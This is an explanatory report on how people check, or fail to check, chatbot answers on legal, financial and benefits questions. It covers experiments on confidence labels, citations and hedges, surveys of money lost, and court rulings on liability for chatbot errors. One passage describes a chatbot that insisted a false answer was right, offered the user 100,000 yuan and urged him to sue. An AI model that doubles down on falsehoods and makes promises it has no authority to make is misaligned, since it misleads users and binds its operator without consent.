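Very little of this evidence concerns legal, financial or benefits questions. The NerdWallet and Evergreen.ai surveys cover money. Biswas and Lin sorted conversations into seven broad topics, none of which was law, money or benefits, and the students' questions were about sport, politics, geography, science and literature. For law, the nearest evidence is JUSTICE's finding that few people relied on a chatbot alone in a dispute, but this doesn't measure how often they checked its answers. None of these studies measured how often people check answers about benefits.

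People may well check more when a lot depends on the answer. The Reuters Institute found that many people verify AI answers about health and politics through traditional sources. F-Secure says people are no more careful with a medical or financial answer than with a casual one, but it has published no figures on checking by subject.

How often people check may also be the wrong measure of risk. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot ten questions about heat pumps, from how noisy they are to whether work can start before the grant is approved. If she looks up only the last answer, she would tell a survey that she rarely checks, even though she has protected her £7,500 grant. Looking up only the other nine would make her appear very careful, but she could lose the grant. To measure the risk, researchers would need to follow people from the chatbot's answer to the application form and record whether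 they opened the official page in between.

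## Why do people leave answers unchecked, and what makes them check?

A homeowner who looks up only one chatbot answer in ten may be using her time well. Checking takes effort, and many answers don't matter enough to justify it. As a rough rule, a check pays when

chance of error × loss if wrong × chance that the check finds the error > cost of the check

People can reason soundly about whether to check an answer and still skip a worthwhile check, because they greatly underestimate how often such answers are wrong. Suppose a wrong answer would cost someone £500, and a half-hour check would find the error 80% of the time. If they believe 2% of such answers are wrong, the check is worth 0.02 × £500 × 0.8 = £8 to them. They value the half hour at £10, so they skip it. But if 20% of such answers are actually wrong, the check is worth £80.

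These figures are only an illustration, but they show that whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on how long it takes. Opening one official page might take five minutes, which costs about £1.67 at the same rate. That would be worthwhile even if only 0.5% of answers were wrong.

Each common explanation for unchecked answers affects one part of this calculation, though people don't usually work through it before asking about a tax code. Confident wording, a friendly tone and citations could all make errors seem less likely. People who know little about a subject may open the right page and still miss the error. Time and professional fees make checking harder to justify.

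### Having an answer at all

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Some participants saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong, and others had no AI. People without AI said they searched the internet themselves for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for people who saw plain AI answers. The people with AI were also less accurate (63.9% against 74.2%), though a 50% error rate is unusually high for a chatbot.

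Some of the drop in searching is reasonable, because the AI answers included links that participants could open to check them. But participants given AI answers said they read the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions, while the software recorded a click for only about one-third. Some may have read only the links' titles. If people overstate their checking as much in surveys, the true rates are well below the reported ones.

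### Confident wording, explanations and citations

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warns that language models fail to convey how uncertain they are, which leads people to rely on wrong answers. The largest recent test of confidence cues is *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), by Warren, Eser and colleagues. The team came from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, which runs its own chatbot. In June 2025 they showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

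Many of the screenshots also carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. When people rated accuracy on a five-point scale, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. The same participants' ratings also averaged 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for wrong ones, so the confidence signs affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, so confident wording probably explains only part of the problem.

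Explanations have a clearer effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered eight general knowledge questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. When it gave a one-sentence answer without links, they agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers. When it added a paragraph of explanation, this rose to 82.8%. Agreement with correct answers also rose, from 67.2% to 78.2%. The explained answers were much longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of giving reasons.

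Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Although looking for contradictions takes almost no effort, people accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones.

Adding three citation links to the one-sentence answers reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. It also made people more confident in their own final answers, most of which were still wrong. When answers had both links and an explanation, as real chatbot answers usually do, people agreed with 76.9% of the wrong ones, almost as many as with neither.

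Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked took about a minute longer on each question. Their accuracy was this low even though the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the 80% chance of finding an error used in the example above would be far too optimistic for such a quick check. However, the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, and a clear official page should be easier to use.

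According to earlier research summarised in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people also tend to trust answers with references, even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant. Their trust usually falls once they check and find the problem.

### Habitual checkers and people who never check

Yazan and colleagues made it unusually easy to check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. The page already showed answers from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 with web search, and three of the six were wrong. For the forest question, it wrongly chose French Guiana, which is a territory of France. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also message the chatbot or use any other site, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

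In total, 87% of participants used at least one of these tools, which included sending messages to the chatbot that had given the answer. About 72% opened another source at least once during the six questions, so roughly 15% checked only by asking the same chatbot. On any one question, about 62% opened another source. A page of Google results apparently counted as a source even if the person opened nothing on it.

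Even these rates are probably higher than in everyday life. Participants knew the extension was recording them, and most people who started the survey dropped out because of it. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with every chatbot answer and finished very quickly. This is normal quality control, but it may have excluded some of the least careful users.

Whether people checked depended mostly on personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a non-AI page for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other pages and more likely to message the chatbot. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers.

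People opened other pages more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they were poor judges of this. They rated one question, about when a country first recognised internet access as a human right, as one of the two easiest, but it was the hardest for chatbots and the one participants most often got wrong. People who felt familiar with a topic were also more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Those who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often.

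Half the participants used a friendly version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The friendly tone didn't change how often they checked, though after allowing for trust and other factors, it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. But these participants weren't detectably less accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which weakens the case against friendly chatbots. Each question had two other wrong options, so some who agreed with the chatbot might otherwise have chosen one of those.

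Surprisingly, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong answer options from search results, so searching was bound to be hard. By contrast, tax thresholds and grant conditions can usually be confirmed on an official page.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Something else about these people may explain their accuracy, so the finding is weak support for Yazan and colleagues' suggestion that people use other AI tools as an alternative way to check answers.

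Messaging the same chatbot more than usual was associated with slightly better accuracy. The researchers had sampled the chatbot repeatedly to get a wrong answer to each question, and the live version could search the web again, so it probably corrected some of those answers. ChatGPT had no web search when Steven Schwartz asked it whether *Varghese* was real. Asking again may work better now than it did in 2023, but without another source, a user can't tell whether the second answer is a correction or a new mistake.

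### Advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested how people in the UK respond to legal advice. They wrote 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law, based on real questions from a Reddit forum. ChatGPT-4o and three specialist lawyers each gave advice on the cases, and 288 people without legal training judged the advice across three experiments.

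In the first experiment, people rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who didn't know who had written it gave ChatGPT's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A repeat with new participants gave a smaller gap, 7.08 to 6.82. When people knew the source, the ratings were almost the same (7.42 and 7.30), mostly because the lawyers' rating rose.

In the third experiment, a new group tried to tell the two apart and did only slightly better than chance. Given one piece of advice from each source, they would have correctly identified which was which about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each experiment used different people, so the results don't show that anyone recognised ChatGPT's advice and preferred it anyway.

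ChatGPT's advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170, so length can't explain ChatGPT's appeal. Its advice was also harder to read, and people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Lawyers also tend to hedge. One told a tenant with a dog that the landlord's spoken promise might have changed the lease, but that this would be hard to argue.

Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess the accuracy of the advice, but two of their published examples are worrying. In one, a man had a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". No British act has that name, but ChatGPT explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer assumed he meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained that instead. In the other, a council had told a homeowner to build a plain timber fence, and ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer said a fence within the height limits doesn't normally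 need planning permission, whatever its colour or material, although there are exceptions such as conservation areas.

A person without legal training is unlikely to spot either problem just by reading ChatGPT's answer. Looking up the act would expose the first fairly quickly. The second would take longer to find, because they would have to find planning rules that ChatGPT hadn't mentioned.

### Stakes, time and the price of advice

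People say they check more when the stakes are high. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 39 people never checked its answers, 14 always did and the rest sometimes did. About 39% said they were motivated to check when a subject was important or high-stakes. Most also wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure about legal matters (77%) or financial decisions (72%), compared with 59% for everyday questions. Warren and colleagues didn't ask about benefits.

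Their screenshot experiment gives some support for this. People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whichever confidence sign or source icon they saw. But the experiment measured only opinions, so it can't show whether people would have checked the answers.

Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason people leave answers unchecked. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking AI takes too long. In the experiment with links, clicking added only about a minute, but most people still didn't click. They had little reason to, since they faced no penalty for a wrong answer.

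When no official page can settle a question, such as whether a landlord's promise changed a lease, the price of professional advice affects whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose a solicitor charges £200 to review the £500 problem above and has the same 80% chance of finding a mistake. The review would be worth its price only if the chatbot's answer had at least a 50% chance of being wrong. JUSTICE found that chatbot users were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice, which is consistent with price deterring people from checking, but those users may have had smaller disputes.

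None of these experiments varied the price of advice, so the effect of price on checking is unknown. Avoiding fees can't be the only attraction of chatbots, because Schneiders' participants rated ChatGPT's advice higher than the other source's even though neither charged them. Fees also don't explain why people skip official pages that are free to read.

### Warnings and confidence scores

The simplest aid is a standard warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Schneiders and colleagues point out that this works only if people read it, understand it and act on it. The same warning appears whether an answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't help people choose which answers to check. None of these experiments tested such a warning by itself.

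Hedged wording and confidence scores can vary from one answer to the next. Kim and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to half the answers some participants saw. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 American graduates answers to medical questions. The answers came with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, red shading on doubtful words, or no uncertainty display. In both experiments, the AI was wrong half the time.

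| Sign of uncertainty | Experiment | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kim and colleagues | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | Kim and colleagues | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | Kim and colleagues | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| None | Villavicencio and colleagues | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | 65.7% | 61.7% |
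| A score for each step | Villavicencio and colleagues | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Doubtful words shaded | Villavicencio and colleagues | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Only the phrase "I'm not sure, but" clearly improved people's accuracy, raising it to roughly the level of people who had no AI. It also led some people to check further. Those shown the phrase did their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers that included it and 23.0% of those that didn't.

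Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so right answers were as likely to be hedged as wrong ones. The hedges helped because almost any extra doubt is useful when a chatbot is wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time, random hedges could easily make people reject more correct answers than wrong ones. In practice, hedges need to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, which depends on how well the model can estimate its own uncertainty.

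People who saw "I'm not sure, but" were also less keen to use the system in future, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. A company whose chatbot admitted uncertainty in this way might lose users to a competitor whose chatbot sounded more confident.

The uncertainty displays backfired in two ways. Shading doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that they did so only when the AI was right. Scoring each step made people check less. They clicked links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have used the scores to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere. The scores came from the AI itself, and checking less didn't make people more accurate.

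Confidence labels can mislead people in a similar way. Before their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the experiment, high-confidence signs made both right and wrong answers seem more accurate. Showing source icons or confidence labels at all had little effect on trust, and that small effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

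Microsoft, citing Kim's research, recommends that software designers use first-person hedges, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users. One phrase it suggests is "I am 60% confident that". Kim and colleagues tested only hedges without numbers, so their results don't show that this one would work.

Making checking easier may be more promising. Several of Warren's interviewees wanted to see the exact passage behind a claim, not just a link. In an answer about a grant, a chatbot could show the sentence about getting a written offer, along with the page's date. The experiment didn't test this, and a short excerpt could still leave out an exception in the next paragraph.

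### Checks that work for law, money and benefits

The most useful checks are quick and likely to find the error. They also use the source that the court, benefits office or bank will rely on, so a mistake should show up before it does any damage.

Readers can check whether a court case exists by searching an official or well-established database. The National Archives runs a free one for England and Wales called Find Case Law, and the Free Law Project offers similar tools for American cases. The false citations in *Varghese* showed that it is better to search by reference number than by name. If the case exists, the next step is to search it for the quotation and read the surrounding paragraphs, since a real case may not support the claim. Databases have gaps, especially for older judgments, so a missing case isn't necessarily fabricated, but there is good reason not to rely on it until someone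 has found a copy.

The official site for acts of Parliament is legislation.gov.uk. A search there should show that no "Road Traffic Offenses law" exists. The site also shows which parts of the UK a law covers and often warns of changes its text doesn't yet include.

**The reader should open the government page and check its date**, which is often the only easy way to tell an old rule from a new one, as with the 2025 and 2026 notices about the Boiler Upgrade Scheme. They should also check which part of the UK the page covers and read all the conditions, not just the amount. This takes longer than checking that a scheme exists, but it can catch the omissions that caused most of the failures in Saturn's test. If two official pages disagree, it is best to ask the organisation that decides the claim, which for a Scottish heat pump grant is Home Energy Scotland.

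**People can look up a firm in the regulator's register.** In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's register lists the firms it has authorised and what each one may do. A search can reveal that a firm is invented, or that a real one isn't allowed to give the advice it is selling. Fraudsters sometimes copy the names of genuine firms, so it is safer to use the phone number or web address in the register than the one in the chatbot's answer. The register doesn't list individual accounts, so to check that a savings account at a real bank exists, a saver has to find it on the bank's own website.

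These checks make sense just before any step that is hard to undo, such as filing a claim, moving money or letting an installer start work. The Scottish homeowner could protect a £7,500 grant by spending five minutes on Home Energy Scotland's page. With the same 80% chance of finding a mistake, that check is worth the time if the chance that the chatbot was wrong is more than about 1 in 3,600.

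## What losses have been documented, and who bears them?

There seems to be no official count of people who have lost money, benefits or legal claims by following a chatbot's answer. The most quoted figures come from two company surveys.

### Surveys of harm

Pearl.com, an AI platform for professional services, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. Of them, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of* (2026). The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) reports that Pearl let respondents decide for themselves what counted as bad advice and didn't ask how they had lost the money. Someone who bought shares at a chatbot's suggestion and saw the price fall could therefore have answered yes, even if the chatbot had said nothing false. Pearl also competes with general-purpose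 chatbots, so it benefits from a high figure.

It is unclear whether the 19% who lost money are a share of all Americans or only of those who took financial advice from AI. *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost* (Kessel, 2025) uses the smaller group in its title and all Americans in its text. Pearl also found that 20% of people had acted on financial advice from AI. If both percentages are shares of everyone surveyed, about 95% of those who acted lost money, which is hard to believe. If the 19% is a share of those who acted, 76 of the 2,000 adults surveyed lost money, or about 4%. The second reading also fits better with Gallup's poll, in which 18% of the people who had sought financial guidance had used AI, or about 14% of all adults.

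Uswitch, which competes with chatbots for people choosing a deal, announced that wrong chatbot advice had harmed more than five million people in Britain. The pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults online from 17 to 21 July 2026. It asked the 837 who had turned to a chatbot for advice whether one had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". About 193 (23%) said yes, and another 13% weren't sure.

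The advice could be about anything, including health and relationships. The most common problem was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by a financial loss (25%), a health scare (24%) and a damaged relationship (21%). Uswitch's estimate that 1.3 million people lost money is based on about 48 respondents. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 950,000 to 1.7 million. Uswitch also doesn't report how much each person lost, so a £5 loss may count the same as a £5,000 one.

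Those 48 people are 2.4% of the sample, close to the more plausible reading of Pearl's poll. Perhaps a few adults in every hundred believe a chatbot has cost them money.

Some people who lost money by following a chatbot's advice might also have lost it by relying on search results or social media. CFP Board's *Bad Online Advice Leads Majority of Americans to Make Regrettable Financial Decisions* (2025) reports that 57% of Americans regretted a financial decision based on misleading online information of any kind. 401(k) Specialist's *Online Financial Advice Could Come with Hidden Costs* adds that 39% had lost $250 or more to bad advice and 18% had lost more than $1,000. The CFP Board certifies financial planners, so it has an interest in discouraging people from relying on online advice.

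### What complaints reveal

Complaint records would be firmer evidence, but the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI. Advice from an AI platform falls outside the service's remit, so its figures would miss most people who lost money by following ChatGPT's advice.

Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, relays reports from groups such as Citizens Advice that complaints involving financial advice from AI are rising. Citizens Advice confirms in its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* that clients have acted on bad chatbot advice and suffered for it. The review gives neither the number of clients affected nor the amounts they lost, so it shows that losses happen but not how common they are.

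Citizens Advice also reports that some clients don't believe its advisers when a chatbot has told them something different. A bad answer can therefore still harm people after they have reached an expert.

Other people are affected too. In a small sample, the ombudsman estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. Some of these replies were clearer as a result, but others cited laws or past decisions that don't exist, and caseworkers had to check them while other complainants waited. Some professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of a client's compensation, sent about 200 pages in reply to a decision of six to eight pages.

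### Losses that nobody records

The Uswitch question covers only advice that "turned out to be wrong", so it misses everyone who never found out. For example, a carer who didn't claim Guardian's Allowance because a chatbot gave her a false rule probably wouldn't report a problem.

Penalties leave a record, but it rarely mentions a chatbot. Suppose a graduate moves abroad and stops repaying his student loan because of the rule that Claude invented in Saturn's test. The lender might demand higher repayments a year later. Its file would show the missed payments, and by then he may not remember where he heard the rule.

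A third kind of loss is too gradual to notice, so it wouldn't show up in complaints. Film Television Auditions' *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes a simulation based on prompts that different people wrote. With income and investment returns held equal, AI's answers to people with low financial literacy led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than its answers to people with high literacy. The gap was nearly 6% for people who had never asked AI for financial guidance. The account is second-hand, and because both sides of each comparison used AI, it doesn't show that anyone would have been better off without it. The results do suggest that the people who most need advice may get worse answers.

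### When a company's own chatbot is wrong

The best-known case in which someone recovered a loss is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the real rule, which did not allow requests after travel.

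Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for a partial refund within days and spent months pursuing it. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

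1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada had been negligent in making it.
4. Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
5. Relying on it had caused a loss.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Of that, C$650.88 was the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares with taxes.

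PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats Moffatt v. Air Canada as the start of a rule that businesses are responsible for what their chatbots say. The law may be heading that way, but the decision carries little legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and a commentary by the legal academic Hedley, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it low-level and superficially analysed.

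Moffatt v. Air Canada is also a poor guide to what would have happened if Moffatt had asked ChatGPT. Air Canada would have had a strong defence, because the false statement wouldn't have been on its website. Moffatt would also have had more trouble showing that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, since it hadn't sold the ticket and doesn't set the airline's rules, especially if he was using a free service. Relying on the answer would have looked less reasonable, because ChatGPT warns users about mistakes and he could easily have checked the airline's own page. Finally, Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, a mistake an AI company's lawyers are unlikely to make.

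### Rulings on chatbot makers

*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a Chinese court case over a wrong answer from a general-purpose chatbot. In June 2025, a man used the chatbot to look up university details for his sibling's college application, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted its answer was right, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

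He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan (CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*). The court dismissed the claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026, and neither side appealed, according to the lawyer Liang.

The main legal question was whether the chatbot's answer was a service or a product, whose maker can be liable for defects without having been careless. The court decided it was a service, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused actual harm (Sixth Tone). He hadn't shown any harm, and the chatbot had no authority to promise money on the developer's behalf. The judges also worried that stricter liability could hold back innovation (Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*).

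Someone who missed a place at university because a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline could prove harm, but it would be difficult to prove that the developer was at fault. A model will make some mistakes even if its developer takes reasonable precautions.

An American court had also ruled for a developer in May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, who sued for defamation. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and the judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors. Neither claimant had lost money by following a false answer, so neither ruling settles whether developers are liable in the typical legal, tax or benefits case.

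OpenAI told Which? that ChatGPT "isn't a substitute for a licensed financial adviser", and Microsoft said something similar. Such statements don't settle who is liable. In Britain, an unfair disclaimer doesn't bind a consumer even if it is in the contract.

### Compensation in Britain

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the Financial Conduct Authority on how AI could change personal finance by 2030, states that people who follow financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot have no formal route to compensation. Consumer law may help in some cases, but the review cites the Law Commission's view that the law's effectiveness depends on the context and that it may need reform.

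The gap exists because the FCA regulates particular activities, including personal recommendations such as telling a named customer to move their pension. If a regulated adviser's software made the £17,500 pension tax mistake from Saturn's test, the client could complain to the ombudsman, but someone who got the same answer directly from Claude could not.

In Mills's survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts, only 40% knew that they would have no formal recourse. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that 40% of young investors wrongly think the FCA regulates chatbots.

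Mills recommended that the FCA review within three to six months whether its rules should cover general-purpose chatbots. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Fatchett (2026) suggests the current rules may already cover them. The FCA says the chatbots' users aren't receiving regulated advice. Fatchett has a point, because a chatbot that knows someone's age, savings and pension can produce something very like a personal recommendation. It is less clear whether the chatbot's developer is in the business of giving financial advice.

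In October 2026 the FCA asked AI companies for clear and consistent disclaimers, but its head of consumer investments said it would not push for new legislation (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)). Better disclaimers could prevent some losses, which users now usually bear themselves, but could also make the remaining losses harder to recover if British judges treat warnings as the American judge did in *Walters*.

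### People who would otherwise get no advice

Audits compare a chatbot's answer with a correct one, but for many people the realistic alternative is no advice. According to Mills, only 9% of UK adults receive regulated financial advice in a year, and about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If a chatbot persuades someone to move £20,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4%, the saver gains £600 a year. An auditor would still mark the answer down if it missed an account paying 4.5%, which would have earned another £100 a year.

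The sums look different when a mistake is expensive. A single £17,500 pension charge would cancel a year's gain for 29 such savers.

Evidence that people gain from AI financial advice is mostly self-reported. Fortune's *80% of millennials and Gen Z who used AI for financial advice* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people for Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company. About two-thirds of adults who had used AI for financial advice had followed it, and 80% of those said it helped their finances. More than half also reported making a bad decision because of AI. If both figures describe the same group, at least three in ten people reported both, so a survey of losses alone would include many people who think they came out ahead.

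The ombudsman has seen AI help people who struggle with written English, and some people with neurodevelopmental conditions, to explain their complaints clearly. Harris thinks this can make a significant difference to them, although the service hasn't published figures on whether they win more often.

Imperfect answers are harder to justify where good help is free. Among the roughly 100 people in Mills's survey who had sought debt advice in the past year, 45% had used AI. Citizens Advice offers free debt advice, so some of these people may have used AI in place of an expert they could have consulted. Uswitch's results suggest some reasons. Of those who would consider a chatbot over a professional, 43% said it was faster than waiting for an appointment, and 21% wanted to avoid feeling embarrassed or judged.

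People with little money are also less likely to use the best chatbots. Only 11% of AI users in Mills's survey paid for a chatbot for personal use, and in Saturn's test the free models failed more often than the paid ones.
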